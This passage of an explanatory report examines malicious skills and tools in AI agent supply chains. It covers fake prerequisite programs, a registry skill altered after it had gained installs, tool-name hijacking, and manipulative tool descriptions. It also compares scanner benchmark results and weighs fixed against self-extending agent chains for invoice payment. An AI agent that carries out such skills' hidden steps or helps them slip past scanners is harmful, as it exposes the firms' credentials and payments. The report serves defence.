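Noma argues that skills resist later tampering because they are usually static files. The Paperclip campaign supports this only for copies already installed. Karli changed the registry copy after it had gained thousands of installs, so everyone who installed it afterwards got a malicious version that still had the clean version's good reputation.

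A static file can also send an agent to something that changes. Of the 703 real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, 607 (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite, usually a separate program that the user or agent had to install. In all 607, the skill's hash would cover only the text, not the program. Two accounts published 81% of the collection, so the figure mostly describes a few campaigns. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test by the security company AIR in which a skill passed review and later led agents to outside content that had changed.

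The six agencies recommend that firms keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. The list should identify each component by its hash or a confirmed source, because a name alone may lead to the wrong component. According to the NSA, some orchestrators automatically look up tool names in public registries or local code, and attackers have used matching names to get their own code loaded. The agencies also advise writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. In experiments by Sneh and colleagues, rewriting descriptions in neutral language reduced the success of manipulated tools but did not eliminate it.

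### How well do scanners work?

Scanners are the only defence here that has been measured extensively, and the results are mostly poor. Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners, some in more than one mode, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they assumed were harmless. They generated most of the malicious skills with a language model and kept only those whose attack worked when an agent ran them in a sandbox. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar comparison of three scanners.

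| Scanner | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest of the nine | MalSkillBench | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | MalSkillBench | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Cisco's scanner, local mode | MaliciousSkillBench, random sample | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Cisco's scanner, local mode | MaliciousSkillBench, separate sources | 2.5% | 1.1% |
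| SkillFortify | MaliciousSkillBench, balanced by source | 56.9% | 49.0% |

The scanners either missed most malicious skills or flagged a great many harmless ones. SkillFortify did only slightly better than flagging half of all skills at random. Adjusting a scanner's threshold for flagging a skill changed the balance between the two errors, but *MaliciousSkillBench* found no threshold that kept both low.

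A 98.4% detection rate sounds excellent, but false alarms matter more when most skills are harmless. If a share p of a marketplace's skills are malicious, the share of flagged skills that really are malicious is

0.984p / [0.984p + 0.234(1 − p)]

If 8% of skills are malicious, roughly Koi's estimate for ClawHub in mid-February, then about 27% of flagged skills are malicious. If only 1% are malicious, that share falls to about 4%, and a marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would remove more than 20 honest ones for each malicious one.

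The abstract of *MalSkillBench* describes the strongest scanner differently, applying the 98.4% detection rate only to malicious code and reporting a collapse in detection of attacks written as instructions. However, the paper's combined score for the scanner is consistent with its false alarms only if the 98.4% covers the whole collection. The scanner would then have missed about 63 skills in total, too few for detection to have collapsed on the 1,300 generated skills that attacked through instructions.

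VirusTotal's low false-alarm rate is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because Guo and colleagues took their harmless skills from those that had passed ClawHub's own screening. *Context Matters* (2026) lists VirusTotal among the scanners in use on ClawHub, where it flagged 36.20% of skills. The test may therefore have left out many of the skills that VirusTotal would have flagged.

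The choice of malicious skills affects the scanner rankings just as much. When Guo and colleagues counted only real malicious skills, VirusTotal rose from near the bottom to the top. Most of those skills came from a few campaigns that delivered conventional malware, which antivirus programs recognise well. A firm that chose its scanner by this result might be poorly prepared for new kinds of attack.

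Scanners also differ in how many skills they flag as dangerous. *Context Matters* reports that OpenClaw's scanner flagged up to 41.93% of skills on ClawHub, while Cisco's flagged 16.74%. Neither figure can be used to estimate how common malicious skills are unless we know which flagged skills were malicious.

Scanners based on language models or agents still flag many harmless skills. In tests reported by *SkillSentry* (2026), they flagged between 42.85% and 53.68% of the harmless skills on one benchmark. Cisco's scanner had the highest rate in its language-model mode, compared with 0.4% for its local mode on a different set of skills. Many harmless skills need to read files, use credentials or contact outside services, and a scanner that checks only their text and code can mistake this for theft.

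*SkillSentry* instead proposes running the skill and observing its effects. For each suspicious effect, it tests whether the effect disappears when the skill is disabled and whether the advertised task requires it. For example, emailing a supplier requires sending a message to the supplier, but not to a stranger as well. The paper reports that, on three benchmarks, this method caught nearly all malicious skills and rarely rejected a harmless one.

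This seems the most promising approach to scanning, but the evidence for it comes from its developers. It also examines a component's behavior only during the test, so it would miss a later change like Karli's. A program that downloads its instructions can behave well until the test is over.

### Free or fixed chains

All these controls work better when a firm knows in advance which components its chain will use. For the invoice job, the firm could fix the versions of the email tool and the skill, allow connections only to the bank, the payments company and the email provider, and issue tokens for only the operations required. An unexpected component would then stand out. This is the strongest argument for a fixed chain, and these protections do not depend on a model recognising an attack or on a scanner being accurate. Velida's health-data assistant, which has its twelve tools written into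 the program, is a simple example of a fixed chain.

The strongest argument for letting a chain extend itself is that people cannot anticipate every task. If a supplier sends an invoice in an unfamiliar format, an agent that can find a converter may finish the job in minutes, while in a fixed chain the invoice has to wait for a programmer. A small firm may have nobody to review new tools. Strict rules may also lead employees to install tools on their own computers, outside the firm's control. And if an agent works in a sandbox with only public data and no credentials, even a malicious tool may do little harm.

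The official guidance leans towards fixed chains. The NSA urges caution about letting agents discover tools at runtime unless the system can verify where the tools come from or whether the agent may use them. The six agencies go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out paying invoices, so it offers little help to firms that already use agents for that. Neither document gives figures for how much harm its measures prevent or how much useful work they block.

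A firm can use different approaches for different tasks. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that tools available to the public work with public data. The manufacturer could let one agent search freely for a converter and test it on a made-up invoice, while a separate, fixed chain held the bank access. If the converter proved useful, a person could review it and add that exact version to the approved list.

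The separation fails if the fixed chain trusts whatever the free one sends. A malicious converter with no credentials could still change the account number on a real invoice. The NSA therefore advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the firm has vetted the tool. The payments chain would need to check the account number against the supplier's records before requesting a token from the bank.
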